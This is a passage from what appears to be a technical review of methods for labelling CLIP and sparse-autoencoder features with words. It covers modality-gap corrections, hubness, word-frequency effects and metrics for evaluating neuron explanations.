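The last term is the same for every word, so the subtraction alone does not change the ranking. Rescaling the words to length 1 afterwards can change it, because the subtraction shortens some words more than others, but the result may be no better. For example, if q is 0.45m, the subtraction leaves "photo" with a dot product of 0.32 and a length of 0.81, and "water" with 0.28 and 0.97. Rescaling gives dot products of 0.39 and 0.29, so "photo" has a larger lead than before. Removing from each word its *own* multiple of m does work, because it leaves only the word's dot product with s.

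Subtracting a constant vector from the words does help in the opposite task, finding images for a word. *Hide and Seek* (2026) subtracts the average text vector q from a concept's vector before ranking images by their similarity to the result. This removes q · x from the score of each image x, which can change the ranking because q · x varies between images.

The example assumes that features contain a shared component, which may not be true of SAE features. An SAE with a learned offset can store the average image vector there and keep it out of the decoder directions. But the offset may not capture all of it, and Dhimoïla and colleagues' very active one-sided features may contain the rest. A shared component would favour words that suit images in general, such as "photo".

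Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek found that their best cosines fell sharply when they subtracted the SAE's offset from the word vectors. This hints that the decoder directions contain a shared component, because the cosines would fall if the directions pointed partly along the offset. However, a change in the lengths of the word vectors could have the same effect.

### How closing the gap can create new hubs

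An obvious remedy is to move the two cones together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied the simplest way to do this, which subtracts αg from every image vector and adds αg to every text vector. The two averages meet when α = 0.5. The test was zero-shot classification. For an image x and a class whose name has the text vector t, the corrected score before rescaling is

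(x − αg) · (t + αg) = x · t + α(x · g) − α(g · t) − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class. The third term gives each class a bonus of αb, where

b = −g · t = q · t − p · t

The correction therefore favours classes whose names lie close to the average text and far from the average image, whatever the image shows. If the right class scores 0.02 higher than another class before the correction, but the other class's b is 0.1 higher, the other class scores higher after the correction when α exceeds 0.2.

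Sato and colleagues checked whether the bonus b predicts which classes become hubs, meaning classes that receive a disproportionate share of the model's answers. At α = 0.5, the rank correlation between b and the number of images assigned to a class averaged 0.74 over ten datasets, ranging from 0.57 on types of aircraft to 0.89 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. b also predicted which classes gained images that CLIP had previously classified correctly, with an average correlation of 0.78.

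As α increased, accuracy first rose and then fell. At the most accurate setting, the correction fixed 3,487 wrong answers and made 1,556 right answers wrong. At the least accurate setting, it fixed 5,238 and made 33,804 wrong. On average, 67% of these new errors went to five classes per dataset.

The formula suggests why a small correction helps. The original score x · t already contains p · t, the similarity between the average image and the class name, which favours some classes over others. With the bonus added, this part becomes

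(1 − α)(p · t) + α(q · t)

A small α weakens the existing bias, while a large α replaces it with a bias towards names near the average text. This is an inference from the algebra, but it fits the finding that moderate correction often spread the answers more evenly over the classes and strong correction concentrated them in fewer classes.

To test whether the bonus causes the new hubs, Sato and colleagues subtracted αb from each class's score, with α = 0.5. The answers became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered in most cases. This is good evidence that the bonus causes the hubs, but only for this kind of correction. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap by training the model further, doesn't cause the same collapse.

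The same algebra applies to feature naming if an engineer subtracts αg from a feature before looking up the nearest word. The subtraction adds −α(g · t) to the score of each word t. Sato and colleagues tested only classification, so their results don't show whether this makes the names better or worse.

### The same correction can help one task and harm another

Sharma and Saxena compared four operations that people describe as removing the gap. They tested them on zero-shot classification, retrieval between images and captions, and search through a pool that contained both. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 100.

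| Operation | Classification | Retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the main gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Remove that direction from every vector | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Remove it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract each modality's full average and rescale (centring) | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

Every operation improves mixed search because the modality gap otherwise causes results to be ranked first by modality and only then by meaning. Ordinary retrieval doesn't have this problem, since all the candidates share the same modality.

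Rescaling vectors to length 1 after removing a direction does particular damage in ordinary retrieval. A vector of length 1 whose coordinate along the removed direction is β has length √(1 − β²) after the removal. Dividing by this length raises positive scores most for the candidates that lost the most length. Sharma and Saxena recovered 95% of the lost recall by adjusting the division with a formula based on the geometry.

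Alomari and colleagues also found that centring lowered retrieval results on COCO in all 24 CLIP models they tested, by an average of 3.4 points per recall measure. They then looked for directions in which an image is more similar to the highest-scoring wrong captions than to its own caption. The two strongest such directions lay close to the overall average and the gap. In the plane they span, matching pairs scored almost the same as random pairs (0.100 and 0.099), so this part of the vectors is almost useless for telling which caption belongs to which image.

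Removing these two directions lowered recall by 8.1 points per measure and made hubs more dominant. Scores in the plane of these two directions tend to be low where scores in the remaining directions are high, so they cancel some of the variation that creates hubs. Shrinking the two directions by 10% improved retrieval in all 24 models and reduced hubness.

Removing m was clearly right in the water example, where m has no useful relationship with the rest of the vector. These results make the choice less clear for CLIP, where m does have such a relationship.

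The evidence doesn't settle whether centring improves feature names. Naming a feature resembles classification, because both compare one vector with a fixed list of short texts, and this resemblance favours centring. But the classification tests used at most 1,000 classes, far fewer than a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and naming also resembles choosing a caption for an image, since both rank texts.

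### One concept with two directions

Centring moves each cone as a whole, so it can't fix a mismatch between individual concepts. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a concept has the same direction in images as in text. For four models, including CLIP, they trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and the text vectors of COCO. They then matched image features with text features that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs. Even matched features with a correlation of at least 0.8 had clearly different directions.

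A second test used COCO's human annotations. For each of 65 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues found one image feature and one text feature that picked out the examples containing it. The directions of the two features had an average cosine of 0.49, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Some of this difference could come from the SAEs, since one might have a single feature for dogs and the other several for different breeds. Randomness in training is a less likely explanation, because features from two SAEs trained on the same modality were closer together.

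Even the right word for a feature may therefore have a modest cosine. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek's cutoff of 0.42 is not far below 0.49, so it could reject many correct names. A wrong word also needs less similarity to outrank the right one. The ranking would stay the same if every concept's direction changed in the same way between images and text, but that isn't guaranteed.

The difference between a concept's image and text directions also explains why an SAE trained on both modalities often has separate image and text features for it. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.49, a single decoder direction halfway between them would miss about 26% of the squared length of each, while two decoder directions could reproduce both exactly. Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough features available and very sparse concepts, training for accurate reconstruction favours separate features.

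They also show that a gap implies different concept directions for images and text. Their model assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts, so if each concept had one direction, the two vectors would be identical and g would be zero. The conclusion depends on the image and caption matching in this way. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow some features to belong to only one modality, which can produce a gap even if every shared concept has a single direction.

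Papadimitriou and colleagues give another reason why a feature may respond to only one modality. Many of the single-modality SAE features they found have directions that barely distinguish images from text. These features probably respond to one modality because the SAE keeps only the most active features for each input. If a feature's values range up to 0.50 for texts and 0.45 for images, and it needs 0.46 to be kept, only texts will activate it. Its direction could still lie close to the right word. This selection rule explains some of the apparent separation between images and text, but not the angles that Lee and colleagues measured between directions.

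### Choosing a correction for feature names

Centring is already common in work on naming. SpLiCE centres both images and words, and *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to directions extracted from the weights of CLIP's attention heads. Centring takes little compute, but it suits image vectors better than decoder directions. An image vector contains the average image, p, so subtracting p removes a component that is present. A decoder direction may contain little of p, and subtracting p would then add an unwanted component of −p.

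Local scaling leaves the vectors alone and corrects the similarities. One version, CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling), would score a word t for a feature d as

2cos(d, t) − r(d) − r(t)

where r(t) is the average cosine between the word and the k features nearest to it, and r(d) is the average cosine between the feature and its k nearest words. Only r(t) affects the ranking of words for one feature. Suppose r is 0.66 for "photo", which is close to many features, and 0.50 for "water". Leaving out r(d), "photo" scores 2 × 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.70 and "water" scores 2 × 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.78. CLIP-Dissect's penalty for words that fit every unit in a layer works on the same principle.

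In Salvy and colleagues' comparison, CSLS reduced the share of antihubs from 20% to 4%, and ICDM, which repeatedly rescales distances, reduced it to almost zero. CSLS also improved retrieval in Alomari and colleagues' tests, though its gain on COCO, measured as a sum of six recall scores, fell from 19.9 to 8.0 when the reference examples came from another dataset. This should be less of a problem for naming, where the model's own features can serve as the reference. A greater risk is that CSLS will penalise a word that is a hub because it correctly describes many units, as "green" would be if 19 units really do detect green.

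Learned corrections can reduce hubness without closing the gap. Alomari and colleagues used 25,000 image-caption pairs to find the directions that favour wrong matches, and slightly shrank a quarter of all directions. Across 21 models, the median share of wrong image results that were hubs fell from 28.1% to 18.7%, while the length of g barely changed. An engineer could apply the correction matrix to features and words only for naming, without changing the model under study. However, the edited models were 1.9 points worse at detecting when a caption mentions an object or attribute that the image lacks, and labelling requires that kind of distinction.

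Lee and colleagues address this by keeping separate SAEs for images and text and matching their features afterwards. One could then name an image feature after the words closest to its matched text feature, which avoids comparing directions across the gap. But the matching relies on which features are active together on captioned images, so it could still pair an image feature for water with a text feature for "boat" if captions mention only the boats.

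Local scaling is probably the best correction to try first, because it needs no captioned images and can reuse cosines already computed for the nearest-word rule. If local scaling changes a feature's label, that feature is a good one to check against images.

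## How word frequency affects labels

Local scaling, like the other corrections for hubs, can only choose among the words in the vocabulary, and it relies on CLIP having a sensible vector for each one. How often people use a word affects both whether it is in the vocabulary and how good its vector is. A rare word may be missing from the vocabulary, or CLIP's training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. Frequency may also shift a word's vector, or crowd other words' vectors around it, in ways that have little to do with its meaning. A larger vocabulary solves only the problem of missing words, so it helps to consider these effects separately.

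### Which words are on the list

The usual vocabularies are lists of common words, but they differ in where the words come from.

| Vocabulary | Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 most common English words | CLIP-Dissect, Discover-then-Name | All phrases, and the names of most species and specialised objects |
| 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from LAION, a collection of web images with captions | SpLiCE | Longer phrases, and things that people seldom mention in captions |
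| The 20,000 common English words plus one word from each WordNet synonym group, 98,619 in total | Sparse CLIP | Many synonyms |

A word list based on ordinary English includes many words that no photograph can show, while one based on captions favours things people photograph. In *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space*, Wu and Bruch (2025) looked for 37,058 English words in several caption collections. They found 71.6% of the words in 12 million web captions, but only 28.7% in COCO's 1.5 million captions.

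When Rao and colleagues removed "bridges" from their vocabulary, one feature's label became "prague", which is odd enough to raise doubts. When the vocabulary lacks a rare word, the wrong label can look plausible. Suppose a feature responds only to trimarans, which are boats with three hulls. Its cosines are 0.33 with "trimaran", 0.30 with "yacht" and 0.27 with "sailing". If the vocabulary lacks "trimaran", the label becomes "yacht". The cosine drops by only 0.03 and the top images look like yachts, but the feature stays inactive on a yacht with one hull.

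The obvious remedy is a longer word list. A longer list makes it more likely that an unrelated word will have the highest cosine by chance, but this risk grows slowly. If the cosines of unrelated words followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of 20,000 would on average be about 4.0σ above the mean, and the highest of 100,000 about 4.4σ.

A bigger problem is that CLIP may have learned little about the added words. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues give the example of MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP whose developers tried to balance its training data. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 images for each, but more than half of the searches, including those for "tailed frog" and "poke bonnet", found fewer than 50 images.

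### How well CLIP learns common and rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in the training data of CLIP and of models that generate images. A training pair counted only if the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. They grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged each model's performance within each group. For CLIP, the averages rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

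accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in frequency adds b points. If b is 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 90,000 examples. The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data from a set of 200 million, which suggests that near-copies of test images in the training data are not the only reason models do better on common concepts.

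Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They compared CLIP's accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the number of training captions that mention the class. The correlation was weak, and it became weaker with more training data. Ordinary classifiers showed a stronger correlation. CLIP even learned some classes from almost nothing. In a training set of 15 million pairs, 29 classes appeared fewer than ten times, and CLIP still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. (The count may have missed some examples.)

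Wen and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to how CLIP is trained. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, so the common classes always compete with the rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch. In one ImageNet-based collection, a batch of 1,024 captions covers only about 600 classes. When they made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each training step, its bias towards common classes also fell.

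The two studies used different concepts and counted them differently, but the averaging probably explains most of the disagreement. Suppose that accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, and that the logarithms of the frequencies have a standard deviation of 1. Other influences, such as how distinctive a thing looks, scatter the concepts around this line with a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation across individual concepts is then

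10 / √(10² + 25²) = 0.37

Averaging over groups of 100 concepts reduces the scatter to 2.5 points, and the correlation rises to

10 / √(10² + 2.5²) = 0.97

The same data can therefore give a weak correlation across concepts and an almost perfect line across groups.

Parashar and colleagues provide a good test of this explanation because they used the same ImageNet classes as Wen and colleagues. They grouped the classes by frequency and found a strong correlation. Their caption counts also agreed closely with Wen and colleagues' for most datasets, so differences in counting are unlikely to explain the different results. When Wen and colleagues grouped their classes, the rare ones did worse on average, but with a wide spread.

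Frequency thus matters on average but is a weak predictor of whether CLIP has learned a particular word. It is a better predictor in specialised areas. Wen and colleagues found that even models trained on at least 400 million pairs depended more on frequency for bird species, flowers and satellite images than for most other subjects.

### Whether the word or the picture is the problem

CLIP can misclassify a concept because it doesn't recognise the concept in images or because its text embedding for the word is in the wrong place. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, but a feature label depends directly on the position of the word's embedding.

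Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, studied three collections of historical photographs labelled with terms from a thesaurus of art and architecture. For each term, they measured how tightly its photographs cluster in CLIP's space and how close the term's own vector lies to the centre of that cluster. The two measures were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.03). For terms such as "featherwork" and "mineheads", the photographs clustered well but the term's vector lay far from them. A feature could therefore represent featherwork perfectly and still get the wrong label, even with "featherwork" among the candidate labels.

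Sebastian and colleagues argue that frequency-based explanations of CLIP's failures mix up these two problems. They didn't count how often their terms occur in CLIP's training data, so their results don't show which problem gets worse when a term is rare.

Replacing a word with a synonym gives better evidence about the effect of the text, because the pictures stay the same. Parashar and colleagues replaced ImageNet's class names with their most frequent synonyms in LAION. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common. Accuracy improved, and across nine datasets the new names also did better than prompts with visual descriptions added by a language model.

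Of existing experiments, this one comes closest to testing how word frequency affects labels, but it doesn't isolate frequency. Parashar and colleagues also used a CLIP text encoder to discard synonyms that it might confuse with other classes, which was important for the improvement. The new names may have worked better partly because they were less ambiguous.

### Frequency and cosine similarity in text models

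Most of the evidence that frequency distorts the vectors themselves comes from text models, and it may not apply to CLIP.

BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word and compared the cosine between the word's two vectors with human judgements of its meaning. They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that best fitted the human judgements in the training data. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but the cosine exceeded the threshold in only 25%. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, but the effect of frequency remained after the researchers controlled for this.

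The likely reason is that a frequent word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues computed the smallest ball containing the word's vectors from ten sentences. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, noticed that frequent words also tend to have longer vectors and proposed a correction:

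corrected similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ α(fₓ) ‖y‖ α(fᵧ)), where α(f) = 1 + m(b − log f)

Here fₓ and fᵧ are the frequencies of the two words, and m and b are constants fitted to human judgements, with separate values for function words such as "the". As f grows, α shrinks, so the correction raises the similarity of frequent words. With the correction, the method recognised 83.7% of same-meaning pairs, up from 74.7%, but 61% of its "same meaning" answers were right, down from 64%.

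Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues attribute the low cosines to the greater length of frequent words' vectors, but length alone can't be the cause, since cosines ignore it. The correction really adjusts for frequency. Using it for CLIP labels without testing would be risky, because CLIP encodes each candidate label once, as a complete text, so the spread of a word's vectors across many sentences doesn't arise in the same way.

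In older text models, which give each word a single vector, words of similar frequency tend to be neighbours. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, describe a rule from earlier work. If the most common word has rank 1, the average rank of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours is about

1,000 × rank^0.17

This gives an average neighbour rank of about 2,190 for the 100th most common word and 4,790 for the 10,000th. The effect is mild, since a hundredfold difference in a word's rank only about doubles the average rank of its neighbours.

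Wen and colleagues found that in CLIP, the names of common ImageNet classes are closer to other class names than the names of rare classes are. This could make common concepts harder to name under a rule that requires the top label to score clearly above the others, like the one in the hierarchical SAE study.

### How frequency can create an association

Clustering by frequency can distort the WEAT. Suppose the target words in X and the attribute words in A are common, those in Y and B are rare, and all four groups are unrelated in meaning. If two words of similar frequency have a cosine 0.01 higher than they otherwise would, each x gets a score of 0.01 and each y a score of −0.01. If the words don't differ in any other way, the effect size d is 2, the maximum. Even a tiny distortion can produce this result because d doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If X and Y have the same mix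 of frequencies, the distortion cancels out.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, found that word frequency affects gender scores based on cosine differences, like those in the WEAT. Two common types of word vector tended to associate frequent words with men, and one of them, GloVe, also tended to associate rare words with women. The pattern persisted when the researchers shuffled the words in the training text, which removes real associations but keeps the frequencies.

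These results concern models that give each word one vector. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues say it is unclear how the low cosines of frequent words in BERT affect association scores. Matching the word groups by frequency is also a sensible precaution for CLIP, though it may not be necessary.

### CLIP's scores for common words

CLIP seems to give higher scores to common words. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used CLIP to score each caption against two images, one that matches the caption and one that differs in a single respect. For a caption about a girl sitting on grass, the wrong image might show dogs sitting on grass. They counted word frequencies in about 13 million LAION captions. Both images got higher scores when the words that fit both, "sit" and "grass" in this example, were more frequent, but the difference between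 the scores barely changed.

Word frequency can still distort labels even though the difference is stable. Castro and colleagues compared two images for the same caption, so any bonus that CLIP gives to a word cancels out. Naming a feature means comparing different words for the same feature, and their bonuses may differ. If "boat" gets a bonus 0.02 larger than "trimaran" on every image, "boat" will win whenever "trimaran" fits the feature better by less than 0.02.

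However, the experiment doesn't show that such a bonus exists. Both images contained grass, so the frequent words were true of both, and CLIP may recognise grass more reliably than rarer things. Telling these explanations apart would require scoring common and rare words on images that show none of the things they name.

If word frequency raises some words' scores for every unit, CLIP-Dissect's penalty for words that fit every unit should remove much of that advantage, and so should local scaling. The plain nearest-word rule does not correct for it.

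### Common caption words are also concrete

A word's advantage may come from its concreteness, meaning how directly it refers to something people can perceive. For example, "banana" is more concrete than "criterion".

In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each word in a caption contributes to CLIP's score for an image. They averaged the results for each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions and compared these averages with human ratings of concreteness. Concreteness accounted for 32% of the variation in word importance. Importance had no obvious relationship with word frequency, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that frequency doesn't explain CLIP's preference for concrete words.

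The conclusion is too strong because the word frequencies come from OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The original CLIP's training captions aren't public, and general text is a poor substitute for them. For example, "criterion" is fairly common in essays but rare in photo captions. Wu and Bruch found rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.35 between a word's concreteness and its frequency in three caption collections. Earlier work had found no correlation between a word's frequency in a general collection of English and its imageability, a property closely related to concreteness.

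Concreteness and word frequency are linked, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the correlation between importance and concreteness is √0.32, or 0.57. If concreteness correlates with caption frequency at 0.35, then frequency will correlate with importance at about 0.57 × 0.35 = 0.20, even if it has no effect of its own. Part of the apparent effect of concreteness could also come from caption frequency.

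Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, used CLIP to compare video from cameras on infants' heads with the speech around them. In a single regression across 1,213 words, concreteness and frequency both predicted higher CLIP scores. But Tan and colleagues counted frequency in the recorded speech, and people may talk to infants most often about things in view. They also warn that a few very frequent words may account for most of the frequency effect. The study makes it plausible that both properties affect CLIP scores, but it doesn't show that frequency in CLIP's training data does.

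A word's concreteness can itself mislead a labelling method. Castro and colleagues found that CLIP's scores rose with the concreteness of the words that fit both images, and that the rise was faster for the wrong image than for the right one. They conclude that CLIP is more likely to accept a wrong text if it contains more concrete words than the right one. A feature that responds to celebration might therefore get the label "cake".

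### An experiment that would measure the effect

There seems to be no published study that directly measures how a word's frequency affects its chance of becoming a feature's label. The synonym experiment by Parashar and colleagues could be adapted to do so:

1. Collect pairs of names for the same thing, such as "sofa" and "settee", that differ at least tenfold in their frequency in the training captions. The names in each pair should be about equally concrete and ambiguous, and have the same number of words.
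2. Choose units whose correct labels are known, such as the output units of a classifier.
3. Label the units with three vocabularies that contain the common name, the rare name or both. The other words stay the same, with a balanced mix of common and rare ones.
4. Count how often each name goes to the right unit and how often it goes to a wrong one.

If the common name is assigned to more of the right units than the rarer one, but no more of the wrong units, CLIP has probably learned the common name better. If it is also assigned to more of the wrong units, it has a general advantage, and repeating the test with local scaling would show whether that correction removes the advantage. If the two names do equally well, frequency matters mainly because it determines which words are on the list.

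With 200 pairs, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect a moderate effect. It should use a CLIP model trained on LAION, whose captions are public, and cover both activation matching and direction matching. For direction matching, the units would have to be features in CLIP's own space whose concepts someone has already confirmed by other means.

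## Scoring a label against the feature's behaviour

Suppose three methods label the boat classifier's feature "water", "lake" and "outdoor scene". All three labels fit a photograph of a lake, so choosing between them requires a score that also covers other images. Researchers have proposed many such scores, based on crowdworkers, annotated datasets, generated pictures or language models. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) shows that nearly all these scores fit one framework, called NeuronEval.

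Each score compares the feature's activation profile with a concept vector, both of which have one entry per image. The concept vector has a 1 for each image that contains the concept and a 0 for each image that doesn't, or a probability where this is uncertain. Scores differ mainly in where the concept vector comes from, which images it covers and which formula is used for the comparison. The images should not be the ones used to choose the label, because a label chosen for its fit to one set of images tends to fit that set better than others.

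### Four formulas and a neuron for pets

Three common formulas count a feature as active only when its activation exceeds a threshold. NeuronEval treats the label as a prediction of when the feature is active, which gives these definitions:

recall = (active images with the concept) / (all active images)

precision = (active images with the concept) / (all images with the concept)

IoU = (active images with the concept) / (images that are active, have the concept, or both)

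Some papers treat the feature as a prediction of the concept instead, which swaps recall and precision. Yan and colleagues do this, for example.

The correlation needs no threshold. For an activation profile a and a concept vector c, it is

mean over the images of (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a neuron that is active on pets. Their probing set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

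| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't show that "animal" is too broad. Precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so it doesn't show that "dog" and "cat" are too narrow. IoU is perfect only for "pet". The correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal", because that concept vector is 1 for every picture and so has a standard deviation of zero.

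### Removing and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 metrics. The missing labels test changes each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. If the original label was right, both changes make it worse, so the score should fall. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations of units that match a concept perfectly.

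Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two were borderline and the other 11 failed. The table gives the results on real units for some of the metrics. The last column comes from another experiment, on units with known concepts. A value of 1 in that column means every correct label scored higher than every incorrect one.

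| Metric | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Correct labels against incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

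Most of the failures happen with rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 images and the label fits exactly those 10. Erasing half of the label's 1s leaves five labelled images and 9,995 unlabelled ones, five of which activate the feature. Each labelled image ties with those five in INVERT's AUC, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975 if ties count as half, while IoU falls to 0.5.

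Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but its value depends strongly on a unit's average activation.

### Why rating the strongest images isn't enough

The most common human evaluation shows people the images that activate a feature most and asks whether the label fits them. This measures recall, because it covers only active images. If the water feature's strongest images are all seascapes, "outdoor scene" scores as well as "water". Broadening a label can't lower its score, because raters don't see the inactive images, such as forests and streets, that the broader label also describes.

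Adding a few random images to the most strongly activating ones hardly helps to detect a label that is too broad. If the correct concept occurs in 0.2% of images and the label wrongly covers another 0.2%, a sample of 25 random images has a 95% chance of including none of the wrongly covered ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the correlation on 25 of the most strongly activating images and 25 random ones. In the extra labels test, the correlation fell for only 60% of units, compared with almost 100% when they sampled all the images evenly.

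Alternatively, people can judge images from the whole range of activations, but this is expensive. With three raters and the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, one label costs about $600. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to $0.72, with two raters and 90 images per label. Its method mostly selects images that activate the unit strongly and that SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scores as likely to contain the concept. It then corrects for this sampling bias when computing the correlation, so an image that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much.

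Rater errors also matter more for rare concepts. The crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept occurs in 1% of images and one rater reports seeing it, the probability that it is there is

(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) = 0.06

Even with two positive ratings, the probability is only 0.31. The method therefore combines the ratings with a prior probability, which is either 1% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for that image.

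Oikarinen and colleagues used the procedure to compare five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two networks. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA (in which a language model runs its own experiments on a unit) were close to 0.12. Linear Explanations may have benefited from choosing its labels with SigLIP. With a prior of 1% for every image, it still came first on both networks, but its lead over the runner-up was only slightly larger than the standard error.

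Rater errors lower these correlations, and so does describing a unit with only one concept. In an automatic version of the test on ResNet-50, a variant of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

### Scoring with generated pictures

*CoSy*, which supplied two of the measures in the comparison of LINE with older methods, uses generated pictures of the label, so it needs neither raters nor annotations. Kopf and colleagues tested its AUC and mean activation difference on the output units of classifiers, whose correct labels are known. For ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean activation difference of 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 and −0.1 for random class names.

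This shows that CoSy can detect a completely wrong label, but it is harder to detect one that is merely too narrow. Every generated picture of a lake contains water and should activate the water feature, so "lake" can score as high as "water". The pictures don't test whether the feature also responds to the sea. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this problem affects any evaluation that relies only on generated pictures, because the concept vector doesn't assign a 1 to existing photographs that contain the concept. Both of CoSy's metrics also fail the missing labels test.

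This helps explain why LINE's labels had a high AUC in the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues but a correlation close to zero on real photographs. A label can name one thing that reliably activates a unit and still miss most of what activates it.

### Predicting the activations from the label

A simulation score, also called an autointerpretability score, tests whether someone who knows only the label can predict the feature's activations. A language model usually does the predicting. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2023, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

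1. Train an SAE on the vectors of image patches.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model caption each of the 16 squares.
3. Take five of the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions and the activation in each square, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the language model this explanation and the captions of ten other images, five of them from the top ten and five random. Ask it to predict the activation in each square.
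5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For one feature, the explanation was "green vegetation" and the score was 0.76. The model often predicted an activation of 9 where the true value was 5, but this had little effect on the score because correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their squares, and the average score fell from 0.354 to −0.014. The score therefore depends on what the captions describe, not on some regularity in the numbers. The control doesn't show that the explanations are specific enough. The mixture of top and random images is like the sampling that failed the extra labels test, although the problem may be milder here because even a top image has squares where the feature is inactive.

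To compare the language model with people, Chiaburu and colleagues gave a similar task to volunteers, who saw the images instead of captions. The analysis covers 16 people and two features, which respond to branches and water. Six of the 20 test images had no activation, so a correlation could not be computed for them. On the other 14, the language model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

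This is very little evidence. The interval includes both weak and strong relationships, and 14 images from two features carry less information than 14 images from different features. A simulation score is mainly for ranking features, and the survey has only two to rank. Both the language model and the people scored higher on water than on branches, but two unrelated rankings would agree half the time. Both features also had obvious names, so the survey can't show how the score behaves on features that people find confusing.

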